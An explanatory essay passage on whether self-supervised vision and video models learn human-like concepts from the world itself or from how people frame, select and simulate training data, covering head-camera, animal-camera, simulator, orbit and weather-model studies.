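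Zeng and colleagues trace some of the differences to particular choices. DataComp has the fewest kinds of object per picture, possibly because its makers kept pictures that resembled those in ImageNet, which mostly show one object each. If so, the habits of the people who took the ImageNet pictures affected DataComp through this filter, although nobody asked for centred objects. V-JEPA 2's selection could likewise pass on the habits of the people who filmed the Kinetics videos.

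The outdoor scenes in YFCC have a different explanation, because its makers did very little filtering. Zeng and colleagues think the scenes reflect what Flickr users like to upload, such as personal photographs, landscapes and social occasions. This selection happens before any pipeline starts. People film a birthday party because they think of it as an event, and they seldom film or upload an empty corridor. Human concepts probably influence this choice far more than they influence a filter for motion blur. The effect of the choice is also much harder to measure, because nobody has a collection of the scenes that people never filmed. NVIDIA, by contrast, can count the clips it rejected, and the VidaForge researchers could train models on theirs.

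## Do human-like concepts still appear when nobody frames or selects the footage?

A camera strapped to a baby's head records whatever is in front of the baby, including long stretches of ceiling. Nobody composes the shots, and people edit the recordings very little. Networks trained on this footage can therefore help show where the human-like concepts in self-supervised networks come from.

One explanation for human-like concepts is that they reflect structure in the world itself. A cup, for example, would stand out because it moves in one piece. The rival explanation is that people arranged the data around their concepts, by centring the cup in the picture or searching the web for "cup".

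If human-like concepts come from how people frame and select footage, a network trained on head-camera video, which nobody framed or selected, should do little better on human categories than an untrained network. If the concepts come from the world itself, the trained network should do much better, and its score should depend mainly on how much the footage shows and how well the training method uses it. Both explanations could be partly right, so the size of any drop relative to training on framed and selected footage also matters.

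### Two years on three children's heads

Most of this research uses a collection called SAYCam. Three children, known as S, A and Y, wore head cameras for one or two hours a week from the age of about six months to two and a half years. Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks on 472 hours of this video without labels or sound. They took five frames per second, about 9 million in all, and mostly used the DINO method. They then tested the frozen networks on nine tasks, such as naming objects and places, and expressed each score as a percentage of what the same kind of network achieved after training on ImageNet:

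| Training data | Average score (ImageNet = 100) |
|---|---|
| Kinetics, 200 hours of YouTube clips of human activities | 74.5 |
| SAYCam, all three children, 472 hours | 70.2 |
| SAYCam, child S only, 194 hours | 69.7 |
| A random tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| Ego4D, 200 hours from adults' head cameras | 65.6 |
| No training | 18.6 |

The network trained on one child's video scores far above the untrained one, and only about five points below the network trained on a similar amount of Kinetics, whose clips people had filmed, uploaded and sorted by activity. This suggests that the way people arrange footage doesn't account for all of the network's performance.

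The network trained on child S also tended to group similar ImageNet categories together, such as different kinds of dogs, birds, vehicles, musical instruments and clothing. This grouping was weak or absent in an untrained network. Some of it may only reflect appearance, since most birds have feathers and a beak, but people also recognise birds partly by their appearance.

The head-camera networks responded less to objects and more to backgrounds than the network trained on all of ImageNet. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, even though photographers had centred the objects in those pictures, so the absence of a photographer may not explain it. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network has to be trained on objects against many different backgrounds before it learns to ignore the background. The head-camera footage lacks that variety because a child sees the same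 few rooms for months.

### More hours, and a gap that stays

A newer collection, BabyView, has better cameras and more families. Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *The BabyView dataset*, describe 868 hours of video from 31 families, recorded by a camera on a child's safety helmet. They trained DINOv2, a later version of DINO, on frames from BabyView and SAYCam together, and compared it with the same network trained on ImageNet. The last column below gives the improvement over an untrained network as a share of the improvement that ImageNet produced:

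| Test | Untrained | Head cameras | ImageNet | Share of ImageNet's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising ImageNet categories | 1.4% | 53.3% | 77.6% | 68% |
| Labelling each part of a scene (higher is better) | 0.5 | 22.8 | 34.7 | 65% |
| Estimating distance (error, lower is better) | 0.886 | 0.505 | 0.456 | 89% |

The shares are rough, because a point of accuracy is harder to gain on some parts of the scale than on others. Still, the head-camera network comes much closer to the ImageNet network on distance than on categories. This would be expected if distance comes from the geometry of the world, while categories depend partly on the people who chose and framed the pictures. The category test also favours the ImageNet network because the test pictures come from the same collection as that network's training pictures.

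More video of the same kind barely helped. Adding the second half of BabyView left the category score at 53.3%, and Long and colleagues estimate from the trend that matching the score from ImageNet training would take more than 10 million hours of video. A network trained on Ego4D's adult head-camera video reached only 54.4%, so the low score isn't specific to footage from babies.

A better training method, however, helped a great deal. Orhan (2020) reached about 25% on the same categories with video from all three SAYCam children. Long and colleagues reached 52.5% from SAYCam alone with DINOv2 and a larger network. Much of the early shortfall therefore came from the learner rather than the footage. Some of the remaining gap may also come from the learner, because random crops of a busy scene can show different objects. *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation*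 (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found that a contrastive network trained on such scenes often became worse at telling categories apart as training went on.

One well-known SAYCam experiment can't help decide between the explanations because its training data included speech, which can supply human concepts directly, as captions do. Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on one child's video and the speech the child heard. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine vision and language, puts the amount at 61 hours and describes the method as a version of CLIP, which learns by matching images to words. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) also pairs SAYCam video with speech, mostly simple instructions and descriptions from the children's carers.

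### The child as camera operator

Nobody frames the footage from a head camera, but the wearer still aims it by turning to look at things. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, a 2025 study of infants at mealtimes, cites eye-tracking work in which 80% of infants' and children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the head-camera picture. Things that interest the wearer therefore tend to appear near the middle, as subjects do in photographs, though less exactly.

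This probably helps networks learn about objects. In *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024), researchers took head-camera video of 38 toddlers playing with their carers and cropped it around the point where the toddler was looking. They made comparison sets by cropping around random points or always around the middle, and concluded that the toddlers' gaze supports learning. Orhan and Lake also accept that the child has already structured the video to some extent.

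Adults make some choices too. The BabyView parents decided when to record and could remove any footage they wanted, and the collection leaves out bath time. But these choices are much coarser than a photographer's, because a parent who switches on the camera at breakfast doesn't choose which frames will contain a spoon.

### Finding an object by moving part of it

The experiment closest to the SmartVault's predictor is a model that predicts the pixels of a later frame. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained one on BabyView alone. The model sees the whole of one frame, *f*₁, and a random 10% of a second frame, *f*₂, from 150 to 450 milliseconds later. It has to fill in the rest of *f*₂, and training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the real frame:

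loss = ‖*f*₂ − Ψ(*f*₁, visible part of *f*₂)‖²

where Ψ is the model. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few visible patches of the second are useful mainly because they show how things have moved.

Aw and colleagues then used the trained model to find objects, without training a probe:

1. They took a picture and chose a small patch of it, for example on a mug.
2. They gave the model a false second frame in which that patch had shifted slightly.
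3. The model predicted the rest of the frame.
4. They marked every pixel that the model had moved along with the patch.

The model treats a mug as one object if the whole mug moves while the table stays still. On a test that counts any distinct, bounded thing as an object, whatever its category, this method did about as well as several systems trained on human-drawn outlines and slightly worse than SAM 2, which was trained on far more human annotation. Using pairs of pictures taken from slightly different positions, the model also identified the farther of two points with more than 90% accuracy.

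A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks. Training on Kinetics, or on about 7,000 hours of more varied video, improved results only modestly. Framing and selection therefore seem to matter little for this concept of an object, which comes from the parts of a solid thing moving together.

The designers of the four steps already knew that objects move in one piece, so their method, like a probe, can miss concepts they did not think to look for. Aw and colleagues also say they leave open how named categories arise. A model can treat a mug as one thing without grouping it with other mugs.

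### Surprise at the impossible

Psychologists test what babies know by showing them impossible events, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and measuring whether they look for longer. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave V-JEPA a similar test. Since V-JEPA predicts its encoder's output instead of pixels, they measured its surprise at time *t* as

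*S*(*t*) = ‖predicted output − actual output‖₁

which adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. They showed the model pairs of videos that matched except for one impossible event, and counted a pair as correct if the impossible video caused more surprise on average. On a test called IntPhys, which covers whether objects persist, keep their shape and move along continuous paths, V-JEPA was right 98% of the time. Untrained networks were right about half the time.

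The results were less consistent on two other tests, where V-JEPA scored 66% and 62%. On one of them, it did no better than untrained networks at detecting when objects passed through each other or failed to react to a collision. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos.

The researchers also trained separate models on each of V-JEPA's three sources of video. Models trained on Something-Something v2, in which people perform set actions such as "uncovering something", scored close to chance. Those trained on Kinetics did better, and those trained on HowTo100M, a collection of online tutorials, did best. HowTo100M is by far the largest source, but training on a random 128 hours of it was still enough to score more than 70% on every property tested. Something-Something v2 is probably bigger than that subset, since it has around 200,000 clips of a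 few seconds each.

HowTo100M's tutorials were the least carefully selected of the three datasets, yet they gave better results. This suggests that neat human arrangement isn't what teaches a network that objects persist. But the comparison doesn't show why the tutorials worked better, and tutorial makers still take care to keep the important things in view.

Garrido and colleagues suggested trying infants' video next. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, training V-JEPA on SAYCam and testing it on IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with moving cameras and more natural scenes. It scored 50%, the same as guessing. V-JEPA 2, trained on over a million hours, scored 52%, and the model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%, while people scored 96%. Because every model was so close to guessing, the test can't show whether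 training on a child's view is better or worse than training on curated footage.

Aw and colleagues' results suggest that the training method is the larger problem. On their own easier test, in which a hand pushes or lifts things, V-JEPA 2 was nearly always right after its usual training but not after training on BabyView. Their pixel predictor, trained on the same BabyView footage, was nearly always right.

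### Cats, dogs and photographs without people

When an animal wears the camera, no person frames the shots. For *EgoPet*, Bar, Bakhtiar and colleagues (2024) collected 84 hours of video from cameras worn by animals, mostly on the neck, and trained a self-supervised video model on it. Cats and dogs account for 94% of the footage, and the rest comes from eagles, turtles and other animals. One of the probes used to test what the model had learned classified whether the animal was interacting with something. It was right 68.4% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the same method trained on Ego4D, which has more than forty times as much video, and 65.6% for Kinetics. With about 700 test clips, differences of three or four points could be partly due to chance. Training on EgoPet also gave lower errors on most tests of predicting the ground under a robot dog, perhaps because the robot's camera is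 at about the height of a pet's.

This is weaker evidence about human influence than it sounds. The model learned by imitating two teacher networks trained on Kinetics and ImageNet, so human photographers influenced it indirectly. People also chose the clips, since owners posted them on TikTok and YouTube, and Bar and colleagues searched for phrases such as "dog with a GoPro" and had someone check the results. The animals also spend much of their time with people and toys.

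Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021), in *PASS*, removed people from the other side of the lens. PASS contains about 1.4 million Flickr photographs with no visible people. Nobody used labels or search terms to choose them, and no photographer contributed more than 80. Asano and colleagues trained the same contrastive method on PASS and several other sets, and used probes to measure how many pictures each network could classify:

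| Training pictures | ImageNet categories | Places | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.5% | 50.1% | 90.2% |
| ImageNet without people | 65.6% | 50.6% | 90.3% |
| PASS | 59.5% | 52.8% | 89.2% |
| Random Flickr pictures without people | 58.7% | 52.7% | 88.6% |
| Flickr pictures without people, chosen to match ImageNet | 62.4% | 51.5% | 90.3% |

Removing people from the initial training images made little difference. After further training, the PASS network located human body parts almost as well as the ImageNet one (64.9 against 65.0), though its initial training images showed no bodies. General visual features seem to be enough of a starting point for learning this task.

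The bottom two rows test selection directly. For the last row, Asano and colleagues used a classifier trained on ImageNet to pick Flickr pictures that roughly matched ImageNet's mix of categories. This raised the score on those categories by 3.7 percentage points over a random choice and lowered the score on places by 1.2. As with V-JEPA 2's curated videos, selecting by human categories mostly improved scores on the categories that guided the selection. The random pictures already gave 58.7% on ImageNet's categories, although people had framed all of them.

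### A world that people built

An indoor camera with no operator would still record mostly human-made things. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby*, a project that compares infants with machines, reports that faces, ceilings and other large, stable structures often fill an infant's view in the first months of life. Once babies start to sit, crawl and handle things, objects come and go more quickly.

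This complicates the choice between the two explanations. Physics makes a cup move in one piece, but people made it a separate object with a handle so that they could pick it up. Toy makers give a toy dog the features that people use to recognise dogs. The structure of a kitchen partly matches human concepts because people made the kitchen. A network could therefore learn a human concept from a recording even if nobody framed or selected the footage to show it.

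The camera's height also affects what it films. A camera on a toddler's head films the undersides of tables, and one on a cat's neck films mostly floor and furniture legs. Both are still in rooms designed for people, with door handles and light switches within an adult's reach.

Writing is the clearest case of a human concept that enters the data through the scene. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), Fan and colleagues trained networks on web images without captions. When a larger share of the images contained text, the networks learned features better suited to reading words and interpreting charts. Nobody told the networks what the writing said, but letter shapes and chart layouts are regular enough for a network to learn from the pixels.

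Video without captions can still expose a model to written language. A street scene has shop signs, and a child's bedroom has picture books. In SAYCam, the camera also printed the time on some of the videos. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) moved its crop up by 16 pixels to exclude these timestamps.

None of these experiments separates the effect of human-made things from that of natural ones. PASS has no people in it but plenty of buildings, and the children and pets mostly lived in houses. The head-camera results show that networks can learn a good deal without a photographer, but not how much the same networks would learn from footage recorded in a forest.

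### One world or one internet

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a bolder form of the explanation that the world supplies the concepts. They argue that as networks get better, their internal representations become more alike, even across images and text, because they all model the same reality. To compare two networks, they checked whether both placed the same items close together. The most similar pair of language and vision models scored about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

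The rival explanation is that the networks agree because they share human-chosen data. Most large models learn from pictures and text that people put on the internet. If photographers everywhere centre dogs, and writers everywhere have a word for them, networks could agree about dogs even if a model trained on other data would not form the same concept. Comparing more models trained on the web can't settle this. A better test is to change the source of the data and see whether the networks still agree.

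Orhan and Lake's networks give mixed results on that test. Networks trained on footage from three children had very similar scores and grouped categories in similar ways, although the children lived in different homes. But the network trained on child S's footage grouped categories most like the network trained on adults' head-camera video. So the kind of footage has some effect on how a network groups things, even when the broad groups are the same.

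In a newer study, Aw and colleagues tested how well a linear formula fitted to a network's activations could predict the responses of human and macaque visual cortex to pictures. They then trained each network on BabyView instead of its usual data. In the higher visual areas, the best match fell by 10.4% for V-JEPA 2, but by only 1.5% to 2.1% for the two sizes of their own model. Their model's similarity to the brain hardly depends on curated video, so shared internet data can't be the main reason for it, though V-JEPA 2's similarity depends more on curated video.

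Even close agreement would not prove that networks use human concepts. Two networks, or a network and a macaque, can represent the same pictures as similar because both respond to edges, textures and the outlines of solid things, which doesn't require a concept such as "cup". The children's homes also share many things, such as cups, that no internet company put there. A stricter test would compare a network trained on footage of kitchens with one trained on footage of places where nobody has built anything.

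## Whose variables does a simulator contain?

Developers use simulators to make training video cheaply, since a computer can produce a thousand collisions without breaking anything. Before anything can move, a programmer has to decide what the simulated world consists of, and people build everything the camera can show, including the laws of motion. Simulated video can still look less human than a home movie, because no camera operator follows the action.

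### A ball and a block

MuJoCo is a widely used physics engine, a program that calculates how simulated bodies move. To make a video of a ball hitting a block, a programmer first writes a file that declares a floor and two bodies: a sphere with a radius of 5 cm and a mass of 0.2 kg, and a cube with 10 cm sides and a mass of 0.5 kg. The programmer also gives each body friction coefficients and a "free joint", which lets it move and turn in any direction. A door would get a hinge instead, which lets only one angle change.

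The engine then stores the state of both bodies at the current moment:

| Quantity | Ball | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the centre (x, y, z) | 3 numbers | 3 numbers |
| Orientation | 4 numbers | 4 numbers |
| Velocity | 3 numbers | 3 numbers |
| Rate of turning | 3 numbers | 3 numbers |

That makes 26 numbers, plus the time. Three numbers can describe an orientation, but the engine uses four because this makes the arithmetic more reliable. *MuJoCo API*, a guide to using the engine from the programming language Julia, therefore lists the number of coordinates separately from the number of degrees of freedom, which are 14 and 12 here.

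At each step the engine adds up the forces from gravity, friction and contact, works out how each body accelerates, and updates the list. For a ball at height *z* with vertical velocity *v*, acceleration *a* and time step *h*, the update is

*v*(new) = *v* + *ha*

*z*(new) = *z* + *hv*(new)

The default time step is 0.002 seconds. If the ball is half a metre up and falling at 1 metre per second, with *a* equal to −9.81 because of gravity, one step changes *v* from −1 to −1.0196 and *z* from 0.5 to 0.49796. For a video with 25 frames per second, the engine takes 20 steps per frame. A renderer then draws the shapes at the positions given in the list, adds lights and a virtual camera, and calculates the colour of every pixel. A colour frame 128 pixels square contains 49,152 numbers, but only 26 of the numbers used to produce it change as the bodies move.

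### Selecting and generating

A simulation is built from its programmers' ideas of what the world contains, so a simulated block will slide forever if they leave out friction. People who film the real world choose which scenes to record, but not how those scenes behave. Their video will show a block slowing down even if they have never thought about friction.

Only events that the programmer's variables can express can happen in the simulation. The block can't chip or get wet, because no variable represents chips or dampness. The programmer's shortcuts also affect how the simulated world behaves. For example, the engine by default fills in the hollows of a detailed shape when it calculates contacts. A ball dropped into a mug made from a single such shape will come to rest on top, as if the mug had an invisible lid. A predictor trained on the video would have to learn this rule, although it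 is false of real mugs.

If a network trained on simulated video represents "objects", it has recovered groups of numbers that a programmer put in the simulator. This shows that the training method can find such variables when they exist, but it is only weak evidence that the method would find objects in real footage, or that the real world divides up the same way.

Researchers often use the simulator's variables to grade the network too. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), which trains video models on simulated pendulums and springs, measures errors in energy with the simulator's energy function. This is an advantage of simulations, because nobody has a list of correct answers for a home movie. In a simulated SmartVault, developers could read the diamond's position from the simulator's variables even when a screen fooled everyone watching the video. But a reporter trained on those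 positions would learn to report the simulator's diamond and might fail on footage of a real one.

Simulations can still teach a network something about the world, because physicists settled on variables such as mass and velocity after testing them on real objects. The network that Wei and colleagues trained on simulated billiards also did well on real tournament shots.

### Gliders

A simulator's programmer doesn't have to declare every kind of object that appears in it. In the Game of Life, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. This rule refers only to cells, yet one arrangement of five live cells reappears after four steps, shifted one square diagonally. Richard Guy noticed this pattern, now called the glider, in 1969, while Conway's group was following a different one.

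People have to search for such patterns because they can't find them just by reading the rule. *Searching for Spaceships* (Eppstein, 2000) describes software that looks for patterns that move across the grid. The software searched a space with 2¹²⁶ states and found a new pattern that moves two cells every seven steps.

In *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022), Paul Christiano uses the glider to ask how people could locate one of their own concepts inside a model that has no variable for it. Christiano imagines scientists who don't know the game's rule and have only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of time steps (0.1% of 0.1%). The scientists find that this happens on 0.01% of time steps, a hundred times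 as often. They guess that something travels from A to B and call it a "glider", without knowing that it consists of five cells.

The scientists then train a model to predict the sensor readings. In the example, the model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, runs the rule for 1,000 steps and outputs the readings at A and B. To find the glider in the model, the scientists look for why it produces so many of these paired firings. Treating every cell as independent explains none of the excess. A better explanation is that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear at the start (a chance of about 0.004% per cell) and nothing blocks the glider's path. The glider then reaches B 100 steps after A, because it travels 25 squares at four steps each. This crude argument predicts a rate of about 0.004%, much nearer to the true figure. To test whether a glider caused a particular pair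 of firings, the scientists check whether one appeared at the start of the model's run and had a clear path.

The method has trouble with unusual cases, such as glider guns, which are patterns that produce a stream of gliders. The explanation refers to gliders that form at the start, so it would probably not count one that came from a gun. Christiano suggested looking for the latest common cause of the two firings, but was not sure this would work.

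Sensor placement affects which concept the scientists form. If both sensors had been in the same row, no single glider could have passed through both, and the scientists might never have suspected that gliders existed, even though gliders would still have crossed the grid. The real world is like the Game of Life in that no programmer declared its objects. Christiano compares finding gliders to identifying a strawberry in a model of quantum field theory.

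### Counting the variables in a video

A double pendulum is an arm that swings from a pivot, with a second arm that swings from the end of the first. It moves chaotically, but physicists can describe its state with four numbers, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, tested whether a network could find such variables from video alone. Their method had three steps:

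1. They trained a network to predict the next frames. It had to pass all its information about the current frames through a list of numbers much shorter than the list of pixels.
2. They treated these lists as points in space and estimated how many variables it would take to describe where the points lie. If *d* variables are enough, the number of neighbours within a distance *r* of a point grows roughly as *r*^*d*. Doubling the distance takes in about twice as many neighbours along a curve, four times as many on a surface, and sixteen times as many if there are four variables.
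3. They trained a second network to compress each list to that many numbers and then restore it. They called the compressed numbers neural state variables.

Chen and colleagues filmed the double pendulum with an iPhone and trimmed the start and end of each video, partly to remove movement that people had caused. A hand in the picture would have added variables of its own. They simulated some of the other systems. For the six with a textbook answer, the estimates were as follows:

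| System | Source | Textbook number | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle moving on a circular path | Simulated | 2 | 2.19 |
| Spiral chemical wave | Simulated | 2 | 2.16 |
| Single pendulum | Simulated | 2 | 2.05 |
| Double pendulum | Filmed | 4 | 4.71 |
| Desk toy with two swinging sticks | Filmed | 4 | 4.89 |
| Double pendulum with a spring for one arm | Simulated | 6 | 5.34 |

The estimates are close to the textbook answer of four, but 4.71 rounds to five. Hod Lipson, one of the researchers, says in a Columbia Engineering announcement (2022) that they thought it was "close enough", and they went on to examine a set of four variables. Knowing the textbook answer thus helped them settle on four.

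Estimates of the number of variables are harder to trust when nobody knows the true number. Columbia Engineering reports 8 variables for an air dancer (a tube-shaped figure that flaps above a fan), 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire. Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson reran the method in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition* (2024) and got 4.3, 5.1 and 10.4 respectively, and 3.5 for the filmed double pendulum.

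The number of variables the program recovered was close to the textbook number, but the variables themselves matched the textbook ones much less well. For the double pendulum, two of the four roughly corresponded to the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. Restarting the program gave the same number of variables but different ones each time.

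This can happen because many sets of variables describe the same motion equally well. If an angle *θ* and an angular velocity *ω* are enough to predict a pendulum's motion, then so are *p* = *θ* + *ω* and *q* = *θ* − *ω*, because *θ* = (*p* + *q*)/2 and *ω* = (*p* − *q*)/2. Much more complicated combinations would also work. Kramer (2022) points out in a commentary, *Learning state variables for physical systems*, that the recovered variables have no units and that an expert has to work out what they mean.

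The single pendulum is the clearest case because a program generated the video from exactly two changing numbers, an angle and an angular velocity. The network estimated the number of variables almost perfectly, at 2.05, but the two it used were not the angle and angular velocity. Zhang and colleagues could not find a formula that produced the network's variables from the angle and velocity, and they saw those variables jump abruptly between frames while the pendulum swung smoothly. A network can therefore predict data well using different variables from the ones people chose to generate it.

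Zhang and colleagues got closer to the textbook by changing the training. They penalised variables that changed abruptly and trained a small network to predict how the variables would change, which favours simple laws of motion. The error of the best formula for the single pendulum fell from 0.34 to 0.006. One of the new variables was

*z*₀ = (0.27 − 0.15 sin(*θ* + 1.48)) sin(2*θ* − 0.9) − 0.74 sin *θ* − 0.26

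This depends only on the angle, but no textbook would use it. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) also found that variables were highly disorganised without a smoothness constraint. In both cases the training objective introduced the human preference for smooth variables, while the video stayed the same.

Human choices also shape footage of a real pendulum. Its manufacturer built it from two rigid arms and some bearings so that almost nothing except two angles could change, whereas a lava lamp has no such short list of moving parts.

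### Planets and the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits learns Newtonian mechanics. They simulated planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws and recorded only the positions, at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million sequences of these positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

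Under Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine how they move next. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model organised around these quantities should use them when it learns a new task from a few examples. They made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of them, trained the model further on each, and tested it on other orbits. The model often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

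They also trained it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance and *G* is a constant. They then used software to search for a formula that fitted the model's predictions. On five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, one of which made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the orbit model had learned piecemeal rules.

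The strange formulas should not be taken too literally, because the search returns the best formula it can find even if none fits well. The force test may also be harder to pass than it looks, because the force formula includes the planet's mass and the positions give the model very little information about it. The planets in this simulation don't attract each other, and a planet's own mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun.

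In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the data format was part of the problem. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so at the start of training the network had no information that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. Even after training, a probe recovered positions from the symbols only roughly (*R*² of 0.86). A network that represents distances poorly will struggle to find a law based on distance. Predictions improved when Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead and added noise to the inputs so that small errors didn't build up.

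Their network still did not arrive at Newton's force when it received 100 past positions at a time. Probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). When the network received only the last two positions, this reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The reason is that, for a short interval Δ*t*,

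**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*)Δ*t*²

where **r** is the position and **a** is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network with two positions needs **a** to make an accurate prediction. With 100 positions it can continue the ellipse instead, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton, and this gave more accurate predictions.

The two papers don't flatly contradict each other. Liu and colleagues simulated a single planet and kept the sun's pull the same in every orbit, so the force per unit of mass depended only on position. Their probes show only that the force can be read from the network, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model uses Newton's quantities in a new task.

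Liu and colleagues' result is especially relevant to the objection that human choices shape the data. They used the size and shape of an ellipse to set each planet's starting point and speed, but the rule that moves the planet specifies only its acceleration. The ellipse follows from that rule, as gliders follow from Conway's rules. Trained on the same simulated orbits, one network learned the programmer's force and another learned the ellipse, depending on how many past positions the developers let it use.

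*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports another network that recovered a consequence of the law of gravity. After the network was trained on simulated orbits, its internal variables followed Kepler's rule that an orbit's frequency is proportional to its size to the power −3/2, with a fitted power of −1.4991. This is good evidence that the network can find a regularity that follows from the simulator's code, but astronomers needed observations of real planets to show that the rule is true.

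### Gameplay in the training set

Developers of video models in 2026 often mix simulated and camera footage. *AlayaWorld* (2026), a model that generates video worlds for users to explore, trained on 222,147 clips. Video game recordings made up 124,116 (56%) of the clips, and another 3% came from a different video generator. The remaining 41% were real footage, such as street walks and tours of houses for sale. Tencent's *Hy-Nomas* (2026) also trained on videos "spanning real and virtual environments". Some scientific records, such as weather reanalysis, are also partly simulation output.

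*AlayaWorld* filters out game interfaces, subtitles and watermarks. This removes the most obvious sign that a clip comes from a game, but the game designers' decisions about what can change remain. In many games, a barrel that the player can blow up has its own variables, while an identical barrel in the background survives any explosion. A predictor trained on enough gameplay might learn to distinguish things that react from things that never do. That distinction holds in games because of how designers build them, but it doesn't apply to barrels in a real street.

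## How raw are the data from weather stations, satellites and particle detectors?

Weather satellites mostly scan the Earth in a fixed pattern, so they cover storms and empty ocean alike. A particle detector surrounds a collision and records what flies out in nearly every direction. Nobody frames these recordings or moves the instruments to follow events, so a model trained to predict them is the closest real equivalent to the predictor in the thought experiments. Weather researchers have built several such models since 2024, whereas most earlier AI weather models learned from data produced partly by a physics model.

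### Filling the gaps with physics

Weather instruments leave large gaps, because there are few stations at sea and many satellites pass over a given place only now and then. Forecasting centres fill the gaps using data assimilation, which combines measurements with a recent forecast from a physics-based model. Doing this for past decades produces a reanalysis, a complete weather record on a regular grid. The best known is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It divides the world into cells about 30 km across and gives values for named variables, such as temperature, humidity and wind, at many heights.

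For a single temperature, the calculation is a weighted average:

*a* = *f* + *K*(*y* − *f*), where *K* = *p*²/(*p*² + *q*²)

Here *f* is the forecast, *y* is the measurement, *p* and *q* are their typical errors, and *a* is the value that goes into the grid. Suppose the forecast is 10°C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 13°C with a typical error of 2 degrees. Then *K* is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the value that goes into the grid is 10.6°C. If a cell has no thermometer, its value comes from the forecast and from measurements elsewhere that the physics model connects to it.

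The real calculation adjusts all the variables together, using 12 hours of measurements at a time. *WeatherReal* (Jin, Weyn and colleagues, 2024), which presents a collection of station readings, points out that ERA5 values can therefore include information from later measurements, which a real forecaster would not have.

The physics model matters even more for satellite data. Satellites measure infrared and microwave radiation from thick layers of air, so the assimilation system has to infer the temperatures and humidities that would produce it. *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations* (McNally, Lessig and colleagues, 2024) reports that satellites can't detect structure much finer than those layers, and that the system takes such detail from the earlier forecast.

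A complete grid is convenient for training a network. *GraphCast* (2022) describes an early AI model that learned from reanalysis. The model could produce a 10-day global forecast in under a minute, and it beat the most accurate conventional system of its type on 90% of 1,380 measures. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that such models still depended mostly on ERA5 for training.

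A model trained only on ERA5 never receives an instrument reading. ERA5 is partly simulator output, with variables that people chose in advance, although millions of measurements repeatedly correct the simulation. McNally and colleagues object that such models have an "implicit, unknown and unquantified dependence" on the physics-based models they compete with.

### Learning from the readings

In July 2024, McNally and colleagues proposed leaving out the physics model. They trained a network on satellite readings by hiding random parts and having it fill them in, then trained it to predict the next 12 hours of readings from the previous 12. They also trained it to predict temperature, wind and pressure at weather stations, without station readings as input.

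In one example from McNally and colleagues, a satellite's visible-light readings were zero over the western hemisphere because it was night there. The network still predicted plausible clouds for the following day, so it must have used other instruments, most likely the infrared ones. The researchers did not compare their forecasts with those of any other system.

ECMWF described a successor in *GraphDOP* (2024). GraphDOP learned from readings taken between 2004 and 2021 by satellites, ground stations, weather balloons and other instruments. To forecast several days ahead, it feeds its own predictions back in as input. One day ahead, its error for temperature two metres above the ground was 15% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Three to five days ahead, it did better than the IFS in the tropics but worse in the northern hemisphere.

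Two differences probably inflated GraphDOP's 15% lead over the IFS. GraphDOP's input included about five more hours of observations. It also trains on station readings, so it effectively learns a statistical correction, while the researchers compared it with uncorrected IFS forecasts. Ordinary statistical correction can cut the IFS's error at stations by 10 to 15%.

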